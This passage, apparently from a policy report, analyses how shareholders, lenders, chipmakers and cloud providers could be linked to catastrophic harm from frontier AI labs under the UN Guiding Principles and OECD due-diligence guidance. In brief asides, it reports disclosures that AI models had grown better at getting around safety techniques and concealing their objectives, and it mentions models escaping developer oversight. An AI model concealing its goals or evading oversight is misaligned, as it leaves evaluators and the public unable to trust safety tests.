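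The NCP reached this decision without investigating the plant, because it was judging how NBIM had responded to a risk and did not need to establish whether POSCO had abused anyone. An investor can therefore fall short of the Guidelines before anyone has proved that the company did harm, which makes the case relevant to harms that have not yet happened.

APG fared better. It accepted the offer of dialogue, agreed on a joint statement with the groups and contacted POSCO, which later consented to an independent investigation. The Dutch NCP's *Partijen bereiken overeenstemming in "POSCO-zaak"* (2013) concluded that APG had acted in line with the Guidelines and added that expectations of a minority investor's influence must be realistic.

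The size of a stake is only a rough guide to that influence. *How the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises Relate to Investors* (2013), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, quotes the Norwegian NCP's view that leverage is "not a mathematical calculation" based on the percentage owned. Investors can build leverage by acting together and persisting. In 2021 APG pressed another company in the group, Posco C&C, over its ties to Myanmar's military rulers. Posco C&C announced that it would end its relationship with a military-owned company, according to *Taking stock of investor implementation of the Guiding Principles* (2021) by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, an expert panel that reports to the Human Rights Council.

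### Two letters from the UN human rights office

While the complaints were pending, OHCHR gave its view in a letter dated April 26, 2013, to SOMO, a Dutch research organization that had helped bring the case. It said that nothing in the UNGPs limited them to investors with majority stakes, and that a minority shareholding was a business relationship.

OHCHR had said something similar in its 2012 guide to the UNGPs, but only about minority positions in joint ventures. A joint-venture partner with 30 percent often negotiates the contract and helps run the project. Buying 0.9 percent of a company on a stock exchange is very different, so the letter extended the earlier guidance considerably. Norges Bank disagreed, telling the OECD in June that the Guidelines applied to the companies in its fund, but generally not to a minority shareholder's relations with them.

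The OECD cautiously agreed with OHCHR. *Scope and application of 'business relationships' in the financial sector* (Gillard, Bijelic and van Lindert, 2014) concluded that a minority shareholding can "in principle" be a business relationship. It reasoned that the Guidelines could use open-ended terms because they were voluntary, while a binding law would need more precise ones. The OECD's working party on responsible business conduct, which represents governments, approved the note in March 2014.

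OHCHR's other letter, sent to the chair of that working party in November 2013, was about the phrase "directly linked". Many financial institutions had told researchers that they were only *indirectly* linked to harm done by their clients. According to BankTrack's *OECD releases letters clarifying banks’ human rights responsibilities*, OHCHR replied that the standards have no such category. OHCHR later cited this letter when explaining that a direct link can pass through several companies, for example when a client uses a bank's money to finance another business that does the harm.

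The word "directly" excludes some abuses by a company's business partners. Roel Nieuwenkamp, who chaired the 2011 negotiations on the Guidelines, gave an example in a note released by the OECD (2014). If a shoe brand buys from a manufacturer that also makes T-shirts for another customer in a different factory, the brand is linked to abuses in making the shoes but not to abuses in making the T-shirts.

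A shareholder probably could not use this exception. An ordinary share is a claim on the whole company, so an Alphabet shareholder cannot say that it owns only the search engine and has no link to Google DeepMind. A lender that finances one subsidiary has a better argument for using it.

The two letters did not settle what a small shareholder should do. In 2015 the Norwegian NCP declined to proceed with further complaints about the oil fund's holdings, again including POSCO, while the OECD was still working on its expectations of investors. The decision appears in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norwegian OECD Natl. Contact Point decides not to proceed with case*.

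### When a shareholder becomes a contributor

The OECD's *Responsible Business Conduct for Institutional Investors* (2017) offers pension funds, asset managers and other institutional investors separate approaches for different asset classes and investment strategies. According to the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, the OECD considers it appropriate to sell a holding when repeated attempts to reduce a harm have failed, when reducing it is not feasible, or when the harm is severe enough. The OECD also recognizes that an index-fund manager may need its clients' consent to drop a company.

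The Working Group expects that institutional investors will more often be directly linked to harm than cause or contribute to it. This fits OHCHR's contribution test, which requires some causal influence on whoever does the harm. The company makes the decisions, and a shareholder with 0.9 percent of the stock rarely makes a harmful decision more likely.

A large stake can increase an investor's responsibility for a harm. The Working Group adopts a scale from the Principles for Responsible Investment, a UN-backed network of investors, under which an investor contributes to a harm if it holds a large stake, knew or should have known about the harm, and did too little to prevent it. An investor with a controlling stake, such as a private-equity firm that owns most of a company, may cause the harm. This is debatable, because an owner that only failed to stop its managers seems closer to contributing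 to the harm than causing it.

The Working Group gives no percentage at which a stake becomes high, and a fixed number would be a poor guide. An investor with 4 percent of a lab and a seat on its board might hear about a failed safety test months before the public does. If the director it nominated then argues for releasing the model anyway, the investor may have encouraged any harm that results. The lab could reply that directors act for the company, not for whoever nominated them, but this argument is less convincing if the investor told the director what to say. An investor with 15 percent and no vote might never hear about the test. These cases are inferences from the factors OHCHR set out for banks.

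Many funds rely on exclusion lists to keep severe harm out of their portfolios. These lists usually cover tobacco, alcohol, controversial weapons and fossil fuels, none of which would include an AI lab. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights considers such lists insufficient because companies in any sector can be connected to abuses. It wants investors to examine a company's own due diligence, its business model and its actual effects on people. Its later *Investors, environmental, social and governance approaches and human rights* (2024) explains how investors can align their existing sustainability policies with the UNGPs.

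### Banks that hold shares for someone else

Sometimes the registered shareholder is a bank acting as nominee, which holds shares in its own name for a client and has none of its own money at stake. The client decides what to buy and sell and may remain anonymous. According to OECD Watch, banks have often argued that they have little or no responsibility for these holdings. Whether they do was relevant to a complaint involving the Swiss bank UBS and Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras.

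OHCHR (2021) advised that a bank that buys and holds shares in a company has a business relationship with that company, even if the money belongs to a client. The bank should assess the risks its clients present and look closely at higher-risk companies. If it finds a problem, it should first use its leverage with the client, then approach the company directly if that doesn't work. Linklaters' *Nominee shareholders responsible for human rights impacts of investees says UN* interprets this to mean that a nominee shareholder is directly linked to any harm the company causes or contributes to.

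This is a lot to expect of a bank that cannot sell the shares on its own initiative. The bank can probably do the most by asking a client why it wants a large anonymous stake in an AI lab, and refusing to hold the shares if the answer is unsatisfactory.

### Four holders of AI shares

None of these documents deals with frontier AI, so we have to infer where shareholders in AI labs fit. In the earlier example, a lab releases a model with weak safeguards, and someone uses it to make a deadly pathogen.

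An index fund owns Alphabet shares because the index includes them. If Google DeepMind had released the model, the fund would be directly linked to the deaths. If Anthropic had released it, the fund could be linked by a longer chain, through Alphabet's stake in Anthropic. The fund's link through Nvidia is less certain because it depends on whether a chipmaker is involved in what a lab does with the chips.

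The fund's manager cannot study every company in the index, but it has little excuse for overlooking frontier AI, where a few very large companies pose an exceptionally severe risk. It should ask them how they test their models and what would make them delay a release, and it should work with other investors if the answers are poor. Because large passive managers effectively own a slice of the whole economy, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights considers it especially important for them to promote public policy that addresses systemic risks. A pension fund that buys the index fund is a step further from the companies, and Gillard and colleagues suggested that it might begin by checking the manager or index provider, which would in turn examine the companies.

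Index managers have a financial reason to do less because they sell nearly identical products and compete mainly on cost. The Working Group found that some save money by standardizing their voting and engagement. This incentive matters more as passive investing grows. In the United States, passive investing in shares overtook active investing in 2019.

An active pension fund chooses to buy Alphabet, so it should investigate before it buys and keep checking afterwards. APG's approach in the POSCO case is a reasonable model. APG decided where to intervene based on how severe the alleged harm was and how much influence it had. Like the index fund, the pension fund would be directly linked to the pathogen deaths, but it could more easily have declined to buy the shares or sold them when Alphabet refused to change. It would come close to contributing to the deaths if it had campaigned for Alphabet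 to cut the staff who test models, and the cuts had left the safeguards weak.

A strategic investor that also sells the lab computing power, as Google and Amazon do with Anthropic, has more influence than its non-voting shares alone give it, because the lab needs that computing power and is counting on further money. The investor should assess all its ties to the lab together and use its supply contract as well as its shares to ask for safety tests. If it builds rival models, an outside expert may have to read the results on its behalf.

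The strategic investor is at first directly linked to the lab's harms through its shares, but the terms of its funding could make it a contributor. A revenue target, like those attached to Google's later payments to Anthropic, is an ordinary commercial term and would not normally count as encouraging harm. It would be different if an investor knew that a lab could reach the target only by releasing a model before finishing its safety tests, and insisted on the target anyway.

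A sovereign wealth fund that buys new shares in a private round gives the lab money for its next models. Because the fund can negotiate before it pays, it should examine the lab's tests and secure an agreement that includes safeguards and a right to continuing information. If it skipped these checks when the danger was foreseeable, it would meet much of the OECD's test for facilitating harm, although the OECD wrote that test for lenders and underwriters.

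People can expect more of the fund because the state owns it. Under the UNGPs, the state has its own duty to protect human rights, and the Working Group says the state should carry out due diligence when it invests. A complaint under the OECD Guidelines may be harder to bring if the fund's home country has not adhered to them, since the fund would have to operate in a country that has. The UNGPs cover the fund in either case.

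### Buying shares that already exist

A pension fund that buys Alphabet shares on the stock exchange pays the previous owner, and Alphabet receives nothing. If the fund had not bought the shares, someone else would have owned them. The fund might reasonably ask how it can be involved in deaths that would have happened without it. Demand for existing shares can raise the price at which a company later sells new ones, but one fund's purchases would rarely make much difference.

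The best reply is in Nieuwenkamp's note, where he wrote that causality is not a factor in deciding whether a company is directly linked to a harm. A company whose activities helped bring the harm about would be a contributor or the cause. So even if the fund is right that its purchase changed nothing, it has shown only that the purchase did not contribute to the deaths.

Nieuwenkamp was giving his own recollection, and he acknowledged that the negotiators had run out of time to discuss how the term applied to finance. But his reading fits Principle 13 of the UNGPs, which expressly covers harm that a company has not contributed to. It explains less well why a fund should care. There is good reason to expect something of a shareholder because it can vote and question managers, regardless of who received the money for its shares. Yet OHCHR holds that a company can be involved in a harm even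 if it has no leverage. For an investor with no leverage, being directly linked to a harm changes little in practice beyond creating a duty to look for leverage and, if it finds none, to consider selling.

The objection matters more when people seek compensation. Buying existing shares will hardly ever count as contributing to harm, so any contribution by the fund would have to come from its later conduct as an owner. OHCHR thinks a bank can eventually become a contributor if it ignores a known abuse for a long time. But a fund with 0.01 percent of Alphabet could argue that its silence had only a trivial effect, which the OECD Guidelines don't count as contribution. Under the standards, most people who own an AI company through the stock market would therefore have no responsibility to compensate its victims.

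## When are cloud providers and chipmakers involved in what a lab does?

Chipmakers and cloud companies can be involved in a lab's harms without investing in it or lending to it, because they sell it the computing power its models need. Most companies that carry out human-rights due diligence began with their suppliers, such as the factories that sew a brand's clothes. Here the lab is the customer, so the supplier has to examine its customer. Practitioners call this downstream due diligence, and governments made it explicit in the OECD Guidelines in 2023.

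### Due diligence on customers

The UNGPs had covered harm linked to a company's products since 2011, but they gave little guidance on what a seller should do. In its commentary on the updated Guidelines, the OECD (2023) defined business relationships to include entities that "receive, license, buy or use" a company's products or services. These entities need not have bought anything directly from the company. If a chipmaker sells processors to a server manufacturer, which sells the servers to a cloud company, which rents them to a lab, the chipmaker still has a business relationship with the lab.

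According to the OECD, sellers should consider a product's intended use and any "reasonably foreseeable improper use or misuse". In the main text of its updated Guidelines (2023), the OECD applies due diligence to the financing, sale and licensing of technology, and asks companies that transfer technology to attach appropriate safeguards.

Under the commentary, individual consumers generally don't count as business relationships, though a company can contribute to harm they cause. In the earlier pathogen example, the person who made the pathogen may have no business relationship with anyone, but the lab's suppliers can still be linked to the deaths through the lab.

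Business groups resisted the change. BIAC represents business at the OECD, and its *Comments on the proposed changes to the OECD MNE Guidelines* (2022) called "sell-side due diligence" a new concept and urged the OECD to reconsider it. A commentary in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Updated OECD Guidelines reconfirm downstream application of due diligence* treated the same text as clarifying an existing expectation. The second reading is more convincing, because a company's products are clearly linked to harm when a customer uses them to abuse people. Lawmakers were less sure, and two of the three EU drafts for a binding law at the time only partly covered customers.

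### A surveillance vendor and its two customers

The OECD AI guidance illustrates the tiers with invented companies. Company X makes software that monitors workers through cameras, emails and chat messages, and flags signs of fatigue or frequent negative remarks about the employer. It sells the software to Company A, which runs a warehouse and has reportedly been fined for unlawful union busting and for monitoring workers without their consent. Company A uses the results to dismiss people it believes are organizing a union.

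The OECD concludes that Company X has contributed to the harm because the company designed a system whose intended use was likely to harm people, didn't include sufficient safeguards, and sold the system to a customer whose record made harm more likely.

In a second case, Company X gives a university access to the same system for a study of worker productivity. The university also uses it to monitor its own employees without their informed consent. The OECD finds that Company X did not substantially facilitate the harm, because the university's reported use was unlikely to hurt anyone and the university was not foreseeably a high-risk customer.

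The software and its weak safeguards are the same in both cases, so the different results depend on who the customer was and what it said it wanted. This is generous to Company X, because a university with a tool for monitoring staff might well be tempted to use it on its own employees, and under the Guidelines, sellers should consider foreseeable misuse. An NCP could reasonably decide a similar case the other way. The OECD doesn't name Company X's tier in the university case, but it is presumably directly linked, since its customer used its product to do the harm.

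In the OECD's third example, Company Y is developing a system to detect skin cancer and buys labeled images from Company B. Many of Company B's workers say that reviewing graphic images has damaged their mental health, and the company offers them no support. Company Y is directly linked to this harm. If it keeps buying and does nothing, it may over time come to contribute to the harm, as OHCHR said of banks that ignore a client's abuses. The same should be true of a seller that keeps supplying an abusive customer, because the Guidelines apply this idea to every kind of business relationship.

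The OECD does not turn these examples into a formal test, but its reasoning rests on four questions:

- Is the customer's intended use likely to harm people?
- Did the supplier include sufficient safeguards in the design?
- Does the customer's record make harm more likely?
- Could the supplier have foreseen the harm?

### A chip sale

Suppose a chipmaker sold 100,000 processors to the lab in the pathogen example. The lab intended to train and run general-purpose models, which is much less likely to harm people than spying on union organizers. The chipmaker also had few safeguards to offer, because a processor does the same kind of arithmetic for a weather forecast as for a chatbot, and nobody can build a filter for dangerous biology into it. On these facts, the chipmaker is probably only linked to the deaths.

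The lab's record could change that. Suppose the lab had already released one model despite alarming test results, and the chipmaker knew this and filled the next order without asking what had changed. The chipmaker would resemble Company X when it sold to the warehouse. The comparison is imperfect because Company X's software did the spying itself, while a chip is several steps away from a pathogen. The case for contribution would be stronger if the chipmaker's engineers had helped the lab with the training run and had seen the test results themselves.

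Chipmakers would struggle to argue that nobody could foresee this type of harm. The AI guidance's list of uses that may be high-risk includes those that make biological weapons easier to develop. It also gives numerous reports of people misusing similar systems as an example of what makes a harm foreseeable. This doesn't mean a chipmaker could foresee what a particular lab would do.

A chipmaker should do most of its checking before it ships. The OECD commentary recognizes that a company may find it harder to monitor or influence a customer after a sale, which makes checks before and at the point of sale particularly important. The AI guidance suggests setting criteria to flag high-risk sales and investigating those sales before approving them, possibly as part of existing export-control checks. This advice is for companies that develop AI systems, but a chipmaker that already screens its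 buyers could use the same method.

Nvidia works with a remarketing partner to help customers resell their older servers, according to its sustainability report (Nvidia, 2026). A check on the original buyer does not cover a later buyer, who may get the machines years afterward.

### A computing contract that lasts for years

A cloud provider supplies a lab every day, on machines that it controls, so it can still respond to what it learns after signing the contract. The OECD suggests that companies consider using leverage after a sale by restricting services that an AI system needs, such as customer support, updates and running servers. A chipmaker may provide the first two, but a cloud provider usually provides all three.

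A cloud provider has more influence over a lab than a chipmaker does, and less excuse for not acting, because it continues to run the lab's model. The chipmaker may have shipped its processors long before the lab's tests produced alarming results. If a cloud provider hears about those results and keeps running the model for a year without raising them, it is knowingly supplying the lab despite the danger. It would therefore move toward contributing to any harm sooner than the chipmaker would.

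A provider cannot assess in advance all the models that a lab will design during a long contract. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon, for example, run until 2036. The provider could write conditions into the contract, such as a right to see independent test results before the lab trains or releases each new frontier model. The OECD recommends building such expectations into contracts and linking future orders to a customer's conduct. A provider that signs for ten years without such conditions gives up much of its leverage by signing. SpaceXAI keeps more leverage because it will soon be able to cancel its contract with Anthropic at short notice.

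A cloud provider can learn something about how a customer uses its services even if it has promised not to read the customer's data. In August 2025, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls from mass surveillance of Palestinians. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, neither Microsoft nor the law firm it hired looked at the customer's content. They used Microsoft's own business records and found evidence that supported parts of the article, including the customer's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. By September 25, Microsoft had decided to disable specific subscriptions while continuing to provide other services.

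The case shows that a provider can learn a lot from its own records and can restrict one service without ending the relationship. It is weaker evidence that routine checks work, because this investigation followed a newspaper article. The records would also be less useful for checking on a frontier lab, because they could show that the lab had used thousands of processors for four months but not whether the resulting model could explain how to make a pathogen. The provider would have to ask the lab for its test results, which it can do without reading the lab's code or data.

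### A provider that also sells the lab's models

Some cloud companies both supply a lab's computing power and sell access to its models. Amazon, for example, offers Anthropic's Claude to its cloud customers. The OECD counts deploying a model as a Group 2 activity "regardless of the distribution channel", so a provider that resells a model is in the same group as the lab for that part of its business. The provider decides which models to offer, who may use them and what checks to apply.

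Suppose the person who made the pathogen reached the model through the provider's platform. The provider would be much closer to Company X than the chipmaker was, because it supplied the AI system itself and could have added safeguards. The AI guidance suggests several, including identity checks, limits on the number of outputs, content filters and suspending the system. If the provider knew from the lab's tests that the model was dangerous and offered it without any of these, it probably contributed to the deaths. If it applied sensible checks and the person got past them with a stolen account, it would more likely be only linked to them.

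If the person used the lab's own app instead, the provider's resale business would have no connection to the deaths, though the provider could still be linked to them through its computing contract. A provider can therefore fall into different tiers for the same model, depending on how the user accessed it.

The lab built the model and knows far more about it than the provider does, which is a good reason for the lab to bear most of the responsibility. But the OECD expects each company to do its part and not shift its responsibility to others, so the lab's failure would not excuse the provider for running a platform without checks.

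### Chipmakers as control points

A company with thousands of business partners can save effort by concentrating on the few that many of the others depend on. The OECD calls these "control points", points in a product's development or trade that offer particular visibility or leverage. Generally, there are relatively few of them, each deals with many other companies, and they already face regulation and audits or soon will. The guidance names semiconductor manufacturers as possible examples, along with foundation models (general-purpose models that other companies build on) and very large online platforms.

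Nvidia uses a similar method for its minerals. It reviews data on smelters, the plants that extract metal from ore, and on whether independent auditors have approved them, instead of inspecting every mine. Similarly, a pension fund that owns shares in dozens of AI companies could ask Nvidia whether it examines the labs that use its chips.

Chipmakers have the first feature, because a few of them supply most of the industry, but it is less certain that they have the second. The EU laws that the OECD cites include the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which mainly regulate AI systems and online services. Governments control chip exports, but an auditor checking compliance with export rules has little reason to ask how a lab tests its models. The pension fund could therefore be reassured by an audit that didn't cover the risk it was worried about.

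A chipmaker is not in a higher tier of involvement just because it is a control point. The OECD's advice on control points is mainly for the companies that deal with them, and it helps those companies only if the chipmaker examines its customers.

### What the suppliers say about their customers

Nvidia accepts that harm done with its products is a human-rights issue. In fiscal 2025 it assessed its whole chain of suppliers and customers and identified five main areas of risk, including "responsible product use". It used the results to update its human-rights policy the following year. But its description of product due diligence is mostly about responsible design and tools that help customers make products safer. It mentions no checks on customers that train frontier models.

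Nvidia is much more specific about its suppliers than about its customers. Over two years it reviewed outside audits of 93 percent of its strategic suppliers. It followed up on their plans to correct problems and worked with some of them on excessive hours and unpaid wages or benefits. It gives no comparable figures for customers, such as how many it investigated or turned down.

In its 2022 *Human Rights Policy*, since updated, Nvidia said that it conducted diligence on customers and did not pursue business it believed to be "illegal, unethical, or immoral". In a 2024 response to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it put more emphasis on the law, saying that customers must comply with US rules, including export controls and restrictions on end use. An American lab could obey all of those rules and still release an unsafe model. Some shareholders proposed an independent report on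 how Nvidia checks its customers but withdrew the proposal, according to PRI's *Customer Due Diligence at NVIDIA CORPORATION*.

In its Global Human Rights Statement, Microsoft commits to respecting the UNGPs throughout the company, from product design to deployment. Its summary of the 2025 investigation says that its contracts prohibit customers from using its services to violate human rights, and that customers must have safeguards such as human oversight and access controls. Microsoft is changing how it reviews national-security contracts before signing them, and plans to review its policies when a project changes or new information appears.

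That last change would suit a frontier lab, since each new model changes what the lab can do. But Microsoft designed it for acceptable-use and national-security policies, and the summary doesn't discuss labs that train frontier models. A shareholder proposal published by IPJC (2026), a Catholic social-justice organization, calls Microsoft's existing human-rights due diligence ineffective.

Amazon and Google have also publicly endorsed the UNGPs, which commits them to examining their customers. But the public can't tell from these endorsements what either company would ask Anthropic before supplying more computing power, or what answers from Anthropic would lead them to refuse.

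### Is a general-purpose chip too remote?

In its 2024 response, Nvidia described its products as "general purpose platforms intended for socially beneficial purposes". A chipmaker could argue from this that a frontier lab's harms are too remote from the chipmaker's own business. The same processors help forecast hurricanes and design drugs. Before the pathogen kills anyone, the lab has to train the model and decide to release it, and someone has to choose to commit mass murder. An electric utility also supplies the lab's data center, and few people would expect the utility to read the lab's safety tests.

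This is a good argument that an ordinary chip sale does not contribute to the deaths. The university example supports it, because Company X was not a contributor when it had no reason to suspect its customer. But the chipmaker could still be directly linked to the deaths. A company can be directly linked to a harm that it did nothing to bring about, and the OECD's definition of a business relationship makes no exception for general-purpose products.

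Read literally, that definition also covers the utility, but the OECD says how much each company should do depends on the severity of the harm and on the company's size, involvement, leverage and technical capabilities. A utility serves everyone in its area and may know nothing about AI. A leading chipmaker sells specialized equipment to a small number of labs and large cloud companies, and its engineers understand what the equipment is for. The chipmaker can reasonably ask those customers how they test their models. Nvidia lists product use among its main risks, which makes it harder for the company to call the subject too remote.

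A more serious reason to limit what a chipmaker does is that the power to refuse any lab it considered unsafe would give it great influence over which labs survive, and it might favor those that buy the most chips. The OECD repeatedly reminds companies to comply with competition law when they use leverage. A chipmaker could better defend its decisions if it asked every large lab for the same independent tests and published its criteria.

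### Where the hardware comes from

The OECD leaves the mining and manufacturing behind the chips out of its AI guidance and refers readers to its separate guidance on minerals and its work on electronics manufacturing. The Manushya Foundation, a human-rights group based in Thailand, finds it "rather absurd" to call the AI guidance due diligence when it leaves out the worst harm. The foundation also criticizes AI companies for using subcontractors whose workers have brought labor complaints in Kenya. This second criticism is less fair to the OECD if those workers label data, because the guidance covers data labeling, as the skin-cancer example shows.

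OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* criticizes the OECD guidance more broadly for failing to identify the many risks AI poses to people and the environment. OECD Watch still considers the guidance a useful resource.

Although the AI guidance leaves out minerals, chipmakers should still follow the Guidelines and the minerals guidance. Nvidia bases its minerals program on the minerals guidance and says that all the suppliers it asked for information responded, but the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US corporate human rights index* (2025) found no evidence that Nvidia had policies on land rights or deep-sea mining. Leaving minerals out of the AI guidance has little effect on catastrophic AI risk, which comes from what labs do with finished chips, but it matters more to people who live near the mines. A company that relied on the AI guidance alone could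 examine every lab it supplies without checking the source of its tantalum.

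## What would due diligence on catastrophic AI risk consist of?

The OECD gives no worked example of a loan connected to a frontier lab, so a bank would have to work out for itself how the six steps apply.

Suppose the builder in the earlier data-center example asks the bank for a $4 billion loan, and the lab will train its frontier models at the site. The lab can't show the bank test results for models it hasn't designed yet. The bank can look at how the current models performed, but mostly it needs to judge how the lab decides whether a model is safe enough to train or release.

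### Deciding which loans to examine

Before anyone applies for a loan, the bank's first step is to adopt a policy that covers AI, put a senior manager in charge of it and make the board responsible for oversight. The OECD suggests setting risk-tolerance thresholds that trigger deeper due diligence. The bank might decide that a specialist team must review any loan for a site where a frontier lab will train models, however good the borrower's credit. When an application arrives, staff only have to decide whether it fits that description.

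Due diligence can miss catastrophic AI risk if a bank's policy classifies loans by what the borrower builds. A data center is a large building that uses a lot of power and water, and banks already know how to assess those. Crosman (2026), in *How banks are navigating the AI data center backlash*, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and other big backers of data centers are rethinking how they manage risk because of opposition from local communities. UNEP FI's *Data Centres and AI Services Sector Brief*, from a partnership between the UN Environment Programme and financial companies, helps banks screen such deals and talk to clients. According to Building Bridges (2026), a sustainable-finance conference, the industry increasingly recognizes the environmental impacts of AI infrastructure, but social considerations lag behind. A bank with such a policy could carefully study groundwater and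 noise, then approve the loan without asking what the tenant will train.

Bankers who earn a bonus when a loan closes have a reason to describe it as financing for an ordinary building. To counter this, the OECD suggests including responsible conduct in staff evaluations.

### Questioning the lab

In the second step, the bank identifies the possible harms and decides which matter most. The OECD advises suppliers of AI inputs to begin by finding out which of their business partners develop AI, and what kinds of systems. The lease names the lab, so this is easy here. The bank can then check the lab's models against the OECD's examples of potentially high-risk uses, which include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uses. A general-purpose model that can answer advanced biology questions should be enough to justify a closer look.

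The bank should then approach the lab directly. The OECD lists the information to request:

- commitments to standards on responsible AI, such as the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI systems
- the significant risks the lab has identified and assessed
- its criteria for deciding which risks to address first
- what it has done or plans to do about them, if possible with timelines and results
- how it tracks whether those measures work
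- any remedy it has provided or helped to provide

A lab could answer all of these at length without telling the bank much. The bank would probably learn more by asking about particular decisions, such as which test result would make the lab delay a release, or whether a manager has ever overruled the staff who run the tests.

The lab may refuse to answer. The bank lends to the builder, so the lab has no obligation to the bank until a contract creates one. The lab may also have trade secrets to protect, which the OECD considers a legitimate concern. A nondisclosure agreement can partly address this. If the lab still won't answer, the bank can use outside assessments, such as academic studies, reports by campaigning groups and safety ratings, while it continues to press the lab.

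Watching the data center itself would be less useful. Holovach (2026), in *Banks financing the AI build-out should learn from power markets*, argues that lenders cannot see what the chips they finance produce, and proposes reporting standards modeled on the energy industry's. Such reports could help a bank check that its collateral was productive. The bank would learn little about danger from them, because a harmless model and a dangerous one can take the same number of chips and months to train.

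By the end of this step, the bank should have a ranked list of possible harms and a view of which tier it would fall into if it made the loan. The greatest weakness is likely to be a lack of expertise. A credit analyst who receives the results of a lab's biology tests cannot tell whether the tests were done well, so the bank would need to hire someone who can.

### Deciding whether to lend

In the third step, the bank decides what to do about the harms on its list. It can lend while the lab fixes agreed problems, wait until the lab has fixed them, or decline. For problems that a business partner can fix, the OECD recommends a plan with clear deadlines and measures of improvement.

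That plan could include some of the OECD's advice to developers. A lab that is not confident it can train a safe model at the planned scale could consider training a smaller or weaker one. It could release a model gradually, as evidence about the risks emerges. If severe harm is imminent, it should responsibly stop development and deployment until it can manage the risk.

The loan makes this advice harder to follow. The builder sized the data center for the bigger model, and the bank depends on the rent. A lab that trained a smaller model could use the spare machines to serve customers, but it might still regret the lease. Competition adds to the pressure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the company's prospectus that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary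 risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company also warned investors that its models' capabilities could "advance more rapidly" than its safety measures. If such a lab slowed down at the bank's request, the lab, the builder and the bank itself could lose money.

The OECD also has a separate list of actions for investors and financial institutions that fund AI development. They can:

- include harm to people in their investment analysis or portfolio risk assessments
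- consult stakeholders about the risks
- raise concerns with the company and ask for more information or action
- ask the company for a clear rationale for adopting AI
- coordinate with other investors
- help to develop better market standards
- sign public pledges with like-minded investors
- file shareholder resolutions where necessary
- vote against directors, or sell if their mandate allows it, when other methods fail
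- announce publicly that they have sold or excluded a company because it failed to carry out due diligence

The list suits shareholders better than lenders, who have no vote and no listed shares to sell. The request for a rationale makes more sense for a retailer considering a chatbot than for a frontier lab, which exists to build AI. The OECD notes that early-stage investors in particular often have leverage because they help shape a project, but a lab that needs a $4 billion data center is long past that stage.

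### Following the loan

The fourth step is to track whether the measures work. The bank should check on the lab periodically, and the OECD advises companies to ask whether risks they once accepted are still acceptable. The bank would do better to review the loan whenever the lab starts training a new frontier model or reports a serious incident than to review it once a year, since a lab may release several models in that time. At each review, the bank would decide whether to pay the next installment.

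The bank also needs to choose its measures carefully. When Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models, it said that medical and biology questions would set off 85 percent fewer safeguard interventions (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Customers had complained that the earlier versions refused legitimate requests. The drop could mean that the safeguards had become more accurate, weaker, or both. To tell which, the bank would need to know how many dangerous requests the old and new safeguards had missed, as well as the number of interventions.

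Some safety measurements may become less reliable over time. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Good test results over the life of a loan would then be weaker evidence of safety than they appeared, because later models might be better at passing the tests without being safer.

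### Reporting and remedy

In the fifth step, the bank should publish its policy, its criteria for ranking risks and the actions it has taken, with due regard for commercial confidentiality and security. Some results should stay private, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could itself be dangerous. But a bank could use confidentiality as an excuse to publish only a statement that it takes AI risk seriously. It could reasonably disclose how many AI loans it examined closely, how many it declined and what terms it usually required, without naming a borrower.

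The sixth step is remedy. Even if the bank is only directly linked to a harm, the OECD expects it to press the lab to remedy that harm. Remedy mostly fails for the largest harms. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Compensation could still matter after a smaller disaster, so the bank could ask what insurance or reserves the lab has. But the bank cannot make up for weak prevention with a promise to compensate people later, because there may be no money left to pay them, or they may be dead.

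### What the guidance leaves out

The OECD says its "risk-agnostic" approach will keep the guidance from becoming dated. OECD Watch, whose members campaigned for two years for a stronger text, considers it a serious gap that the guidance doesn't name AI's many risks. It wanted examples of harm to human rights, workers, the environment and competition. It also criticized the OECD for not discussing repressive governments as users of AI. The Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC) made a similar complaint in *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*.

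Neither organization was mainly concerned with catastrophe, but the criticism applies there too. A bank could follow all six steps and never consider the possibility that a lab's model kills millions of people, because the guidance does not include that risk. The OECD's examples of high-risk uses would help a bank identify weapons risks but not loss of control, because a model escaping its developers' oversight is not a customer's use of the model.

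The OECD's approach does have an advantage, because a list that governments agreed on in early 2026 might have left out loss of control, and banks could then have treated the omission as permission to ignore it. OECD Watch also values the guidance for covering aspects of due diligence that many other AI laws and standards miss. The OECD plans to publish online examples for specific risks and types of company, and one about a frontier lab's lender would be a good way to fill the gap.

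### Evidence a bank could obtain

Most of the evidence about a lab's safety comes from the lab. The leading labs publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they plan to apply when a model has them. A bank can learn from a framework what the lab has promised, but the lab can change it. Anthropic had committed to halt development if its safety measures fell behind, but in February 2026 it replaced that commitment with nonbinding plans. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus suggests that the company will host outside evaluators but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. A bank that lends for fifteen years should assume that the lab will rewrite its framework many times before the loan is repaid.

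Labs also publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. These are much more specific than frameworks. They can show that a model gave useful help with a dangerous task, or that a safeguard blocked most attempts to misuse it. But the lab usually chooses which tests to run and which results to publish. A system card also comes out only when the model is released, long after the bank has to decide on the loan. The bank can still use the cards for earlier models to see what the lab did when a result was bad.

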